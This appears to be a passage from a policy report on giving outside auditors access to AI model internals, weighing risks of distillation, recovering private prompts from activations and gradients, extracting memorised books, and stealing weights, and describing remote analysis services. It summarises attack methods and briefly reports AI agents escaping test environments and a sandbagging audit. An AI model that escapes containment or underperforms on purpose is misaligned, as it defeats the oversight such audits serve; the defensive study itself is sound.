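Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) ran the most relevant comparison in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*. At Google DeepMind, they used a 3.4-billion-parameter Gemma model to train student models with 123 million and 735 million parameters on up to 168 billion tokens. Some students learned from the teacher's logits, and others also learned from its hidden layers, with the same computing power. Adding hidden layers made the students slightly but consistently better at predicting text, though it didn't consistently improve their scores on practical tasks. Guigon and colleagues think the technique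 may need a breakthrough to become important in pre-training.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. Student models that matched the teacher's hidden states did 2–3% better than those that matched only its logits, at every size tested, and both kinds did 4–9% better than students without a teacher. But these students were cut-down copies of the teacher, which nobody could make without its weights. A competitor would have to start from a different model, and matching hidden states is harder when the two models' hidden-state vectors differ in size.

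*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a method that avoids that difficulty by training a probe on the teacher's hidden states to solve a particular task, then training the student on the probe's answers. The student isn't trained on the hidden states themselves, so it can have any design. This improved the students, apparently because the teacher's hidden states contained information that was missing from its answers. A competitor could in principle use an auditor's probes in the same way, although a lie detector is much less attractive to a competitor than a probe that solves valuable problems.

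All three studies compared activations with logits or with the teacher's answers on specific tasks. None directly measured how much a competitor who already has millions of text answers would gain from activations. That gain might be larger than 2–3%, since logits contain much more information than a single chosen word. Finlayson and colleagues mention distillation as one use for full logits, and suggest that companies may withhold them partly to prevent abuse.

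Large-scale distillation also needs far more data than most probes do. Guigon and colleagues trained their student models on up to 168 billion tokens. The lie-detection probes in Goyal and colleagues' study needed at most 3,000 transcripts, and FAR.AI trained much better probes on about 150,000 examples. A limit on how much an auditor can record would therefore hinder large-scale distillation long before it hindered most probes. It would do less to prevent distillation for a single narrow task, which needs far less data.

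According to the study that found the 2–3% benefit, a teacher's saved hidden states can train any number of students without running the teacher again. This is useful to a company working on its own models, but it is also another reason to keep an auditor's recordings on the developer's servers.

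## Whether activations and gradients reveal training data or private text

Activations may reveal the text the model was processing, even if nobody can use them to rebuild the model. Researchers have recovered long prompts almost word for word from the activations of open models. Gradients may reveal the examples they were computed on, though recovery works under narrower conditions. Closer access to a model might also make it easier to extract passages it memorised in training, but people have extracted memorised text without seeing any internals.

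### Recovering a prompt from activations

The problem first came up with text embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, and search tools use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) showed that a trained program could often turn embeddings back into text, and concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as raw data. Some organisations store embeddings instead of the text because they assume that nobody can recover it.

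*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that the 2023 method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its strongest setting. Elaasar and Lopes tried the method on newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. They exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from one of OpenAI's embedding models. The health texts often had stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to reconstruct, so the higher figure doesn't show that medical records are especially exposed.

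An auditor who sees activations may get much more than one embedding, because the model produces a vector for every token at every layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that these vectors preserve the whole prompt. If *s* and *s*′ are two prompts and *r*(*s*) is the final vector at the last token of *s*, then

*s* ≠ *s*′ ⟹ *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*s*′)

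with probability one, for a standard language model that starts with random weights and goes through ordinary training. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. It may seem surprising that a few thousand numbers can identify a very long prompt. But a model accepts only a finite number of prompts, while the numbers in a vector can in theory take infinitely many values. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and never found two prompts with the same vector.

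The proof doesn't make a prompt easy to recover, just as a fingerprint belongs to only one person but can't be used to find that person without records to compare it with. So Nikolaou and colleagues also built a recovery method and tested it on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model. The method recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered 10-token prompts perfectly from compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

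The method requires the model itself and every token's vector at one layer. The last token's vector alone is enough in principle to recover a prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left a practical way to do this to future work.

Later papers mostly support the result but add some limits. The proof treats activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no matching vectors between different prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few matches, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest prompts to tell apart also became harder to separate as prompts got longer. Exact recovery may therefore be less reliable for a long conversation than for a short question, though an occasional match between two prompts would protect very few users.

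Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, examined which words a recovery method gets wrong. Using the last layer of GPT-2, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with one setting and 97.5% with a more thorough search. Most failures involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. This is bad for privacy because content words, such as a name or a diagnosis, usually matter more than function words.

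### Longer prompts, and an auditor without the weights

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) considered a safety auditor who follows the rules during an audit but secretly keeps the activations and later tries to recover users' prompts from them. They tested 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens and compared how often different signals allowed a prompt to be recovered exactly. The activations came from Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

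| Signal | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Text answers | 16% |
| Logits | 25% |
| Activations at layer 2 | 53% |
| Activations at layer 8 | 48% |
| Activations at layer 16 | 32% |
| Activations at layer 24 | 27% |
| Activations at layer 32 | 4% |

Some prompts could be recovered from the model's answers alone, because an answer often repeats much of the question. Using activations from early layers tripled the recovery rate. The rate was low at the last layer, probably because of a weakness in the method. Słowikowski and Majewski did far better at the last layer of GPT-2, although their prompts were shorter and their model was smaller. A developer might share only the last layer's activations, which were enough to detect familiar lies in Goyal and colleagues' study, but this may not protect the text.

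Logits can also identify a prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how Nikolaou and colleagues' proof extends to a model's full list of next-token probabilities. An auditor who receives all of these probabilities for a private conversation may be able to recover text from them, even without activations.

Dong and colleagues also tested much longer prompts. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the original tokens that the method found with the share of its output that was correct. The method recovered none of the long prompts perfectly, but many were easy to follow. In a 384-token message about a family dispute, it made mistakes such as writing "boyfriend" for "friend", but the story was still clear. The method also worked on a Llama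 model with 70 billion parameters.

In those long-prompt tests, the person reading the activations also had the weights, which an auditor with structured access would not have. Dong and colleagues therefore tried to recover prompts without the weights and scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. They needed activations for other texts similar to the private ones, which an auditor with AL3 access could normally obtain. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is therefore a good way to protect the weights, but it doesn't by itself protect users whose activations leave those servers.

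Auditors sometimes alter activations, as Zahedi and colleagues did in the Dallas experiment. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that altered activations didn't correspond to any real prompt, and that Nikolaou and colleagues' method couldn't invert them. Altering activations therefore limits exact recovery of the prompt, but it is a weak safeguard because auditors usually want the unaltered activations too, to see what the change did.

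### Whose prompt it was

Recovering a prompt that the auditor wrote reveals nothing new, except for any text the developer added, such as a hidden system prompt. The lie-detection experiments described earlier used questions and scenarios that researchers had chosen, not customer messages. For audits like these, a developer can't reasonably cite users' privacy to justify withholding activations.

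But an auditor might need activations from real conversations to find out how a chatbot treats distressed people, or whether a probe that works in the laboratory also works on ordinary traffic. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that anyone who stores or transmits them should have the same data-protection duties as they would for the prompts. They note that Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's parameters are not personal data. That argument was about information from training and did not cover the activations a model produces while it reads a user's message.

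An auditor who already has permission to read the conversations learns no new text from the activations. The risk is greatest when a company withholds the transcripts to protect its users but shares the activations instead, thinking they are safe to share. The auditor might never try to recover the text from them, but a thief could, or anyone who found them after a mistake like METR's with its database.

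### Blurring the activations

Dong and colleagues tested four ways of protecting shared activations, including two kinds of random noise and coarser rounding. None stopped someone without the weights from recovering text unless it also made the model much less useful.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, searched more systematically for a compromise, testing 1,536 ways of adding noise. None gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness against an attacker who knew how the noise had been chosen. One design cut the attacker's success rate by a factor of 13, but the rate rose to 100% when the attacker took the noise into account. Another kind of noise reduced recovery from 94% of GPT-2 prompts to none, but removed much of the activations' usefulness.

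The main privacy test was also easier for the attacker than reconstructing a prompt from scratch, because the attacker, given the activations from a single token, only had to pick the right prompt from a long list. This is a realistic danger if someone already suspects what a user wrote, so sharing only one vector per conversation isn't necessarily safe.

Bell measured usefulness by how well the model could still predict the next word from the noisy activations. An auditor's probe needs only the part of the activations relevant to its question, so it might tolerate more noise. Developers therefore have a reason to test noise on the actual probe before ruling it out, though an acceptable amount may not exist.

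A noise level that works on one model may also fail on another. *DeepInvert* (2026) reports that the same defence protected Qwen3.5 27B better than Llama 3 8B, because the values in Qwen's activations were smaller. The noise had an average size of 0.056 in both cases, which was about 67% of the average for Qwen's activations (0.084) and 15% of the average for Llama's (0.366).

### What gradients reveal about the examples behind them

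Most research on leakage from gradients comes from **federated learning**, a way for several organisations to train a model together without pooling their data. Hospitals, for example, can each calculate gradients on their own patients' records and send only the gradients to a central server. The server combines them and updates the shared model.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that images and short sentences used in training could be reconstructed from gradients alone, although people had long assumed that sharing only gradients kept such records private. The reconstructed images were nearly identical to the originals, and the sentences, which came from a conference website, had only small errors. The experiments used very small groups of examples and models whose weights were still random, so they showed that leakage was possible but not how common it would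 be in practice.

The number of examples matters because a gradient adds their contributions together. Suppose a layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix of weights. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the token vectors, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the gradients at the layer's output, then the gradient for the weights is

*G* = *x*₁*g*₁ᵀ + *x*₂*g*₂ᵀ + …

With one token, every column of *G* is a multiple of that token's vector. If the vector is (1, 2), all the columns lie on one line, which rules out any token whose vector points in a different direction. With two tokens whose vectors point in different directions, the columns can span the whole plane, so the check no longer rules out any token. Real models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the check works for correspondingly more tokens.

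*DAGER* (2024) used this property to recover groups of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from the gradients of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT. The total number of tokens in a group had to be smaller than the width of the model's vectors. Larger models usually have wider vectors, so their gradients can expose more text at once.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, got past that limit on models with up to 6 billion parameters. They recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from gradients covering up to four times as many tokens as the vectors had numbers. Their attacker also had less access than the server, because it was an ordinary participant that saw only the combined update. But recovery fell toward zero as the updates covered more text, and the full method worked only on models with a particular internal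 layout.

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is in practice. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the attacks, tested leading ones under realistic conditions, and found them "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". The attacks worked only early in training and became much harder when each participant made many updates before sharing the result. Simple processing of the gradients, such as rounding, stopped the attacks without reducing the model's accuracy. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) similarly found a high risk for updates based on a single medical image, but not for participants who trained on more images and made many updates.

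Most of that evidence is about images, and newer attacks on text make it somewhat less reassuring. Shrikanth and colleagues' results didn't change across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local updates. But they also found that the *DAGER* method recovered no complete sentences in their setting, even below the method's supposed limit, so a strong result in one setting may not carry over to another.

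Noise seems to protect gradients better than it protects activations, but it can make the model less accurate. In one test, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 sentences without noise and none with any amount of noise they tried. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, noise strong enough to stop recovery lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 76% to about 45%.

For most audits, these attacks are not a reason to withhold gradients. An auditor searching for a harmful prompt computes gradients on text they supply. The calculation uses only that text and the model's weights, so the attacks could recover only the auditor's own text. The risk arises if the developer shares gradients computed on customers' conversations or training examples. An auditor might request gradients on training examples to find out which ones caused a fault in the model. The developer should then treat the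 gradient for a single example like the example itself.

### Text the model memorised in training

Extracting training data doesn't require access to a model's internals. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models and obtained two entire copyrighted books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost verbatim from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

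Those were the extreme cases. The researchers tried only fourteen books, mostly with one attempt each, and the model often reproduced part of the first chapter before departing from the text. A model may therefore have memorised a book even if an attempt failed. The results also don't show which company's models are safest, and the companies may have changed their systems since.

Open models allow more precise measurements because researchers can see the probability of every token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely models were to continue passages from books word for word for 50 tokens. The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

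*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole continuation about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and a tester who can only sample the model's output would need around 200 attempts on average to see the continuation once. A tester with access to log-probabilities can calculate that chance from a single pass.

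Memorisation varied widely between books and models. Larger models tended to memorise more, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books.

Log-probabilities therefore make memorisation much easier to measure, but auditors can only look up the probability of a passage they already have. They learn something about the developer's training data but get no new text. A developer facing a copyright lawsuit might still object strongly to the measurement.

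A model's activations could in principle reveal more than its outputs, because it might hold a memorised detail internally without writing it, as Gemma did with "Texas" in the Dallas experiment. The closest evidence on whether this helps auditors comes from Cywiński and colleagues' tests on models with planted secrets, where black-box methods did best. This is only weak evidence that internals add little, because a planted secret differs from a private address that appeared once in the training data.

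Even at AL1, an evaluator can switch off safety filters, including any that block long quotations. So a developer worried about memorised text probably has more reason to limit and log what evaluators extract from an unfiltered model than to withhold activations.

### Checking whether a document was in the training data

**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can harm someone even though it doesn't recover the record. If a model was trained only on the files of patients with a certain disease, knowing that a person's file was among them reveals their diagnosis.

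Zhu and colleagues describe earlier research in which a classifier trained on gradients could tell whether an exact record was in another participant's current batch. This is good evidence that gradients can reveal membership during shared training. It is harder for an auditor to tell whether a finished model was trained on a particular document, because the developer may have used the document months earlier, along with a vast number of others, and the auditor doesn't see the gradients from that time.

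Auditors have legitimate reasons to check whether a training set contains particular items. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such checks could help identify copyright violations, and that a model's test scores mean little if the test questions were in its training data. They also explain that developers resist because training data is expensive to assemble, may contain personal information that privacy law protects, and could expose the company to copyright claims. Some of these are good reasons to keep the documents private, but a company's wish to avoid liability is a poor reason to prevent the check.

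An auditor may be able to have the training data searched directly instead of inferring from the model whether a text was in it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial in which an outside evaluator searched a private collection of more than 200,000 documents for mentions of three biological agents. The evaluator wrote the search using imitation data, and the research group EleutherAI, which held the real documents, reviewed the code and ran it. The search flagged about 60 documents, and the evaluator received a summary but not the documents.

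The search was fairly crude, finding 79% of the relevant documents for a common soil bacterium but only 57% for influenza. The evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI had run it on the right data. Still, the search was a more direct way to check the training data than examining activations, and it exposed less text than handing over the collection would have.

The table compares the signals an auditor might receive. "Nobody" means that the signal gives the auditor no new text.

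| Signal | Whose text it exposes | When exposure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Authors and people described in the training data | The model memorised the passage and someone gets the model to repeat it |
| Log-probabilities for a known passage | Nobody, but they may show that the model memorised it | The auditor already has the passage |
| Full logits for a private prompt | The person who wrote the prompt | Someone can reconstruct the prompt, which is less reliable than using early activations |
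| Activations on the auditor's prompts | Nobody, except for any hidden text the developer added | The developer hasn't already shared that text |
| Activations on user conversations | The users | Someone has the vectors for each token, and either the weights or activations for many similar texts |
| One activation vector per conversation | The user | Someone has a list of likely prompts to compare it with |
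| Gradients on the auditor's text | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Gradients on training examples or user conversations | People who wrote the text or appear in it | The gradient covers a small amount of text and has no added noise |

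## Whether auditor access makes it easier to steal the weights themselves

Nobody appears to have published a way to rebuild a whole language model from its activations, so a thief who wants the model needs the weight file. Auditor access can make that file easier to reach, for instance if the thief steals an auditor's password or exploits a flaw in auditing software that runs alongside the model. Much of this risk has little to do with activations, because anyone with an account on the developer's network creates some of it.

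### How thieves could reach the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. RAND explains that weights are an attractive target because a thief avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated that anyone who had the weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

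The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them, mostly against targets unrelated to AI. The four categories that matter most for audits are stolen credentials, insiders, gaps in the security system and suppliers.

Attackers can guess passwords, trick people into revealing them or take them from an infected computer. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, the attackers got into an employee's home computer through media software that was missing a fix released more than two years earlier. They then recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material.

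Insiders may help a thief for money, under threat or because someone has deceived them. RAND points out that a spy can hide who they work for and pretend to be working for a cause the employee supports, such as making the company more open or slowing down AI.

A thief doesn't always have to defeat the security system. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and internal messages, because an access token covered more files than intended. A company can also guard the main copy of its weights well but forget about a backup, an old training checkpoint or a copy a researcher made for a short experiment.

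Attackers can reach a company's network through its suppliers. Thieves stole the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target by breaking into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and using its access to Target's network.

In the other five categories, attackers exploit flaws in software, undermine the access controls, eavesdrop, break in physically or use methods specific to AI, such as model extraction. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary cyberattacks, but their assessments of extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Refusing to show auditors any activations doesn't stop a thief from stealing the weights from a forgotten backup.

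### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the table lists a few of the added measures.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a record of who used them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
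| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. SL3 is the most relevant level for audits because it is the first meant to stop insiders, and an auditor with an account is in some ways an insider. RAND recommends reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and making them work through restricted software. It notes that most uses of a model don't require reading the whole weight file. Auditors don't need to read the whole file to record activations either.

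The experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

SL3 also calls for an elite external team, with access to the system's design and code, to test the company's defences. A developer that followed this advice would already be trusting outsiders with information that could help someone steal its weights, so it would struggle to argue that no outsider can be trusted with activations.

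It is hard to tell which level a particular developer has reached, because companies can't responsibly publish every detail of their defences. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) uses the same kind of framework for protecting the know-how behind AI models. It says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures it recommends at the lower levels. This is an informed guess, and it doesn't establish how well those developers would withstand an attack by a determined insider or a state.

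### What happened to LLaMA

The best-known leak of a leading model's weights began when the developer gave copies to outsiders. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) presented the model as a public release and part of the company's commitment to open science. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that Meta in fact approved researchers case by case. Approved researchers could download the weights of four versions, the largest with 65 billion parameters.

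About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

In a June letter (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak predictable. They asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or its own restricted environment. In a statement VentureBeat published in 2023, another developer, which called Microsoft its technology partner, said it already gave third parties access through an API to keep the weights and source code under control.

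Once researchers had downloaded the weights, any one of them could leak the file through carelessness or dishonesty, and Meta couldn't get it back. If Meta had provided access through an API instead, a thief would have had to break into its servers. An auditor who reads activations through an interface has no file to pass on, so the leak is evidence only about the risk of handing out copies.

Even as evidence about the risk of sharing copies, LLaMA is an extreme case. Meta wanted many researchers to have the model, whereas a developer might give a copy to one evaluator under a strict contract. That would probably be safer, but a single leak would be just as permanent. RAND counted LLaMA as the one clear case by 2024 of an irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time, and a model from the French company Mistral as arguably another.

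### What an auditor adds

In its discussion of stolen credentials, RAND says that auditors, like employees, may have privileged access to a company's internal network. An attacker who takes over an auditor's account could start the next stage of a theft from there. The danger depends on what the account can reach. If it can only send prompts and receive activations, it is of little use to someone who wants the weights, unless the interface has a flaw. An account on the network where the developer's researchers work is far more useful, even if the auditor needs it only to read internal test reports. A developer worried about theft should probably think harder about how it delivers those reports than about the activations.

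The auditor may also connect from a laptop that the developer doesn't manage. The LastPass breach shows how much can depend on one badly maintained computer. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access, and that developers and evaluators agree on common standards.

Access can also outlast the audit. An unused account is a good target for theft because its owner won't notice anything odd. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for ending access, and searches for dormant accounts. Their example is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder publicly accessible, exposing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. There was no evidence that anyone had misused it. The exposure came from a configuration mistake rather than an old evaluator account, so it is weak evidence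 of how often leftover access causes harm. But the precautions take little effort, and developers need them for contractors and former employees anyway.

The risk most closely tied to activations comes from software, because a program that records or changes them has to run where the model runs, close to its weights. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that could let a malicious program read data other programs had left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including weights. RAND also warns that AI software is young and depends on a great deal of outside code, so a company can't assume even the standard tools are secure.

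At SL3, code that touches the weights should do only simple things and use as little outside code as possible. But auditors often want to run research software, which changes constantly and relies on many libraries. For some audits, including experiments like the Dallas one, the developer could write and check the tool itself, which is much less risky than running whatever program an auditor sends.

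Audits can also create more copies of the weights. Even AL1 access includes earlier snapshots and versions without harmlessness training, so the developer has to keep those files available. Fine-tuning produces another version. Each of these versions may be nearly as capable as the released model, and some have weaker safeguards. Reading activations creates no new weight file, so a developer mainly worried about extra copies may have more reason to object to fine-tuning than to sharing activations. It can reduce the risk by protecting the copies as carefully as the original and deleting them after the audit.

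### How evaluators protect what they hold

An evaluator that works through an interface still has to protect its credentials, the model's outputs and perhaps recorded activations. METR described its precautions in February 2026. Staff log in with FIDO2, a standard designed to resist phishing, and can use most services only from approved computers. METR controls which programs those computers can run. Requests to a model pass through METR's private network, and each needs an authorisation token. For every evaluation of an unreleased model, METR makes a secret copy of its testing software that only the people on that project can open.

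METR also monitors its logs for signs of a stolen account and gets security advice from outside experts. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers whether an organisation's controls are well designed on a given date, not whether they work over the following months.

Much of this protection didn't help against the theft of METR's key for public models a month later, because a researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server. But METR's separation of sensitive projects did limit the damage because, according to METR, that researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data. METR could also cancel the key once it understood what had happened.

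Since then, METR has tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside machines and begun reviewing the security of applications that researchers want to put online. It has also hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and made credentials expire sooner. The attackers who probed its systems in May used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses, so other small evaluators should probably expect similar attempts.

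To meet RAND's SL3, a company must make sure its suppliers' security matches its own. If developers applied this to evaluators, a small nonprofit might need defences as strong as those of a company with vastly more money. When METR described its improvements in August 2026, it was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer. Limiting what evaluators hold seems more realistic than expecting each of them to match a frontier developer's defences.

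AI agents escaped test environments in 2026, so evaluation systems also have to contain the models they test. METR reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

### Auditors compared with staff and cloud suppliers

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Employees who train and run models may work with the weights for years, while Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging audit took a small team about two weeks. Auditors in a similar exercise who could use the model only through an interface would probably add little to the risk that the developer's own staff already pose.

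Cloud suppliers are even closer to the weights, because they may own the machines that store them. RAND describes an attacker who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key, forged login tokens and got into accounts at dozens of organisations. A similar failure at a company that hosts a model could expose the servers that hold its weights, whereas a stolen account for reading activations wouldn't expose them by itself.

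Still, auditors add to these risks without replacing any. An evaluator that works for several developers is an unusually good target, because one break-in could yield credentials for all of them. In 2022, hackers broke into a supplier of Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, and then reached 366 companies through Okta. RAND's warning about invented causes may also apply to safety evaluators, some of whom would sympathise with a request to make AI companies more open. But many of the developers' own employees share those sympathies, and more employees than evaluators can reach the weights.

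A dishonest auditor would probably find it easier to take know-how than weights. RAND expected the weights of frontier models to fill terabytes of storage, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them. Some technical insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's 2026 report.

Neither RAND nor Hurel and colleagues name a case in which someone stole weights through an auditor's access to activations. This is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders have had such access and thefts may stay secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

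## Running the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers

An auditor can use a model's activations without receiving them. The auditor writes a program that records the activations and computes something from them, the developer runs it on the machine that holds the model, and the auditor gets the result. An ordinary interface already keeps the weights on the developer's servers. This arrangement can keep the activations there too, so a thief who breaks into the auditor's systems won't find them.

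To build a lie detector this way, the auditor would send the developer labelled transcripts and training code. The developer's machine would run the model on each transcript, train the probe on the activations, and then delete the activations. The auditor would receive the finished probe, or only its scores on a second set of transcripts. A cautious developer would also check the code before running it and the results before releasing them.

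### From releasing models to auditing them

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed releasing AI models through controlled interfaces instead of publishing them. He distinguishes between sharing a model as information and lending it as a tool, and compares lending to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The developer can later revoke access to a model it lends, but it can't take back a file it has shared.

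Shevlane was mostly concerned with misuse by customers. But he also suggested that an outside researcher could upload a tool for analysing a model, and the developer could run it and send back the results. He left open how detailed the analysis could be before it revealed too much about how to recreate the model, and whether researchers could study individual neurons or only broader features such as the activations of whole layers.

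In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety to find out what access researchers would need. Of these, 25 tried to explain how models work internally, and none of the 25 relied only on a company's API. In 14, the researchers studied a model their own organisation had built, and in most of the others they used openly available models.

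Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" with more functions than commercial APIs. They pointed out that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations it learns from. Researchers can also switch off part of a model and study the effect without knowing the original values.

The 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about how much a developer could keep hidden while running an auditor's analysis on its own servers. One thought it was possible to map where a model handles a piece of information without showing anyone the underlying numbers. Another thought any such service would reveal a lot about the architecture, including how many components the model has and how large they are. Bucknall and Trager's own list of core features for a research API included logits and fine-tuning but not activations.

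In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) applied the idea to audits. They preferred that auditors work on the developer's premises, where the developer has the most control. But they expected governments to resist foreign inspectors without an international body like the one for nuclear energy, so they looked for ways to make remote audits safer.

Tlaie and Farrell sort the threats by how much skill and harmful intent each requires. An evaluator who stores a password carelessly intends no harm, whereas a state agency that breaks into the evaluation system needs both skill and determination. The paper's list of remedies is useful and includes restricted interfaces, added noise, permanent logs and limits on bandwidth, but Tlaie and Farrell didn't test any of them in an audit.

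### A working service for open models

Researchers already run experiments like these remotely on open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, and NNsight, the software researchers use with it. An experiment goes through five steps.

1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model, which gives the structure of its parts but not the weights, and writes ordinary Python code that refers to those parts.
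2. NNsight turns the code into a graph, a list of operations and the points where they attach to the model.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF's servers, which already have the model loaded, run it and carry out the researcher's operations at the right points.
5. The researcher's computer receives only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three of its neurons to a fixed value, which reversed the meaning of its answer. Their code returns the model's full output, including the logits, although the researcher only wants the top-ranked word. That doesn't matter for an open model, but the developer of a closed one would want the server to return only that word.

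Keeping activations on the server also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, an earlier service that sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then receives them back. The two were about equally fast at running a model without changes, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations. In that test, NDIF's server computed the difference between two logits and returned only the result.

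NDIF offers researchers free remote access to its models. In October 2025 it opened a public test of Workbench, a tool for exploring the inside of a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code (NDIF, 2025). It was also recruiting users for a pilot that would make more models available remotely.

NDIF doesn't host closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the same design for their closed models, and encourage them to do so. Anthropic already had an internal system for inspecting models remotely, called Garçon, by 2021. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model for safety. NDIF's graphs let many people share one copy without interfering with each other.

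NDIF is good evidence that auditors could do most of their experiments remotely. It is much weaker evidence about security, because anyone with the model providers' permission can download the weights. NDIF also lets users work with a copy of the parameters, which goes beyond what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. A developer that keeps its weights private would have to remove that function. It would also have to decide whether to share the outline in the first step. Sharing it would reveal the number and size of the model's components, as Bucknall and Trager's interviewee feared.

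### What each control protects, and what it costs

A developer that runs auditors' analyses still has to decide what those analyses may do and what may leave its servers. Most controls make some kinds of audit harder.

| Control | Loss it mainly addresses | Audit methods it impedes |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only use | Tampering with the model, and extraction that depends on choosing a layer's inputs | Swapping or suppressing activations, and fine-tuning |
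| Selected layers | Recovery of private text, or extraction of the last layer, depending on the layers withheld | Probes that combine layers, and tracing a computation through the model |
| Aggregate results | Recovery of private text, and distillation | Examining individual cases, and developing new tools |
| Added noise | Recovery of private text | Detecting rare faults or small effects |
| Review of submitted code | Weight exfiltration | Secret tests, and research software that changes often |
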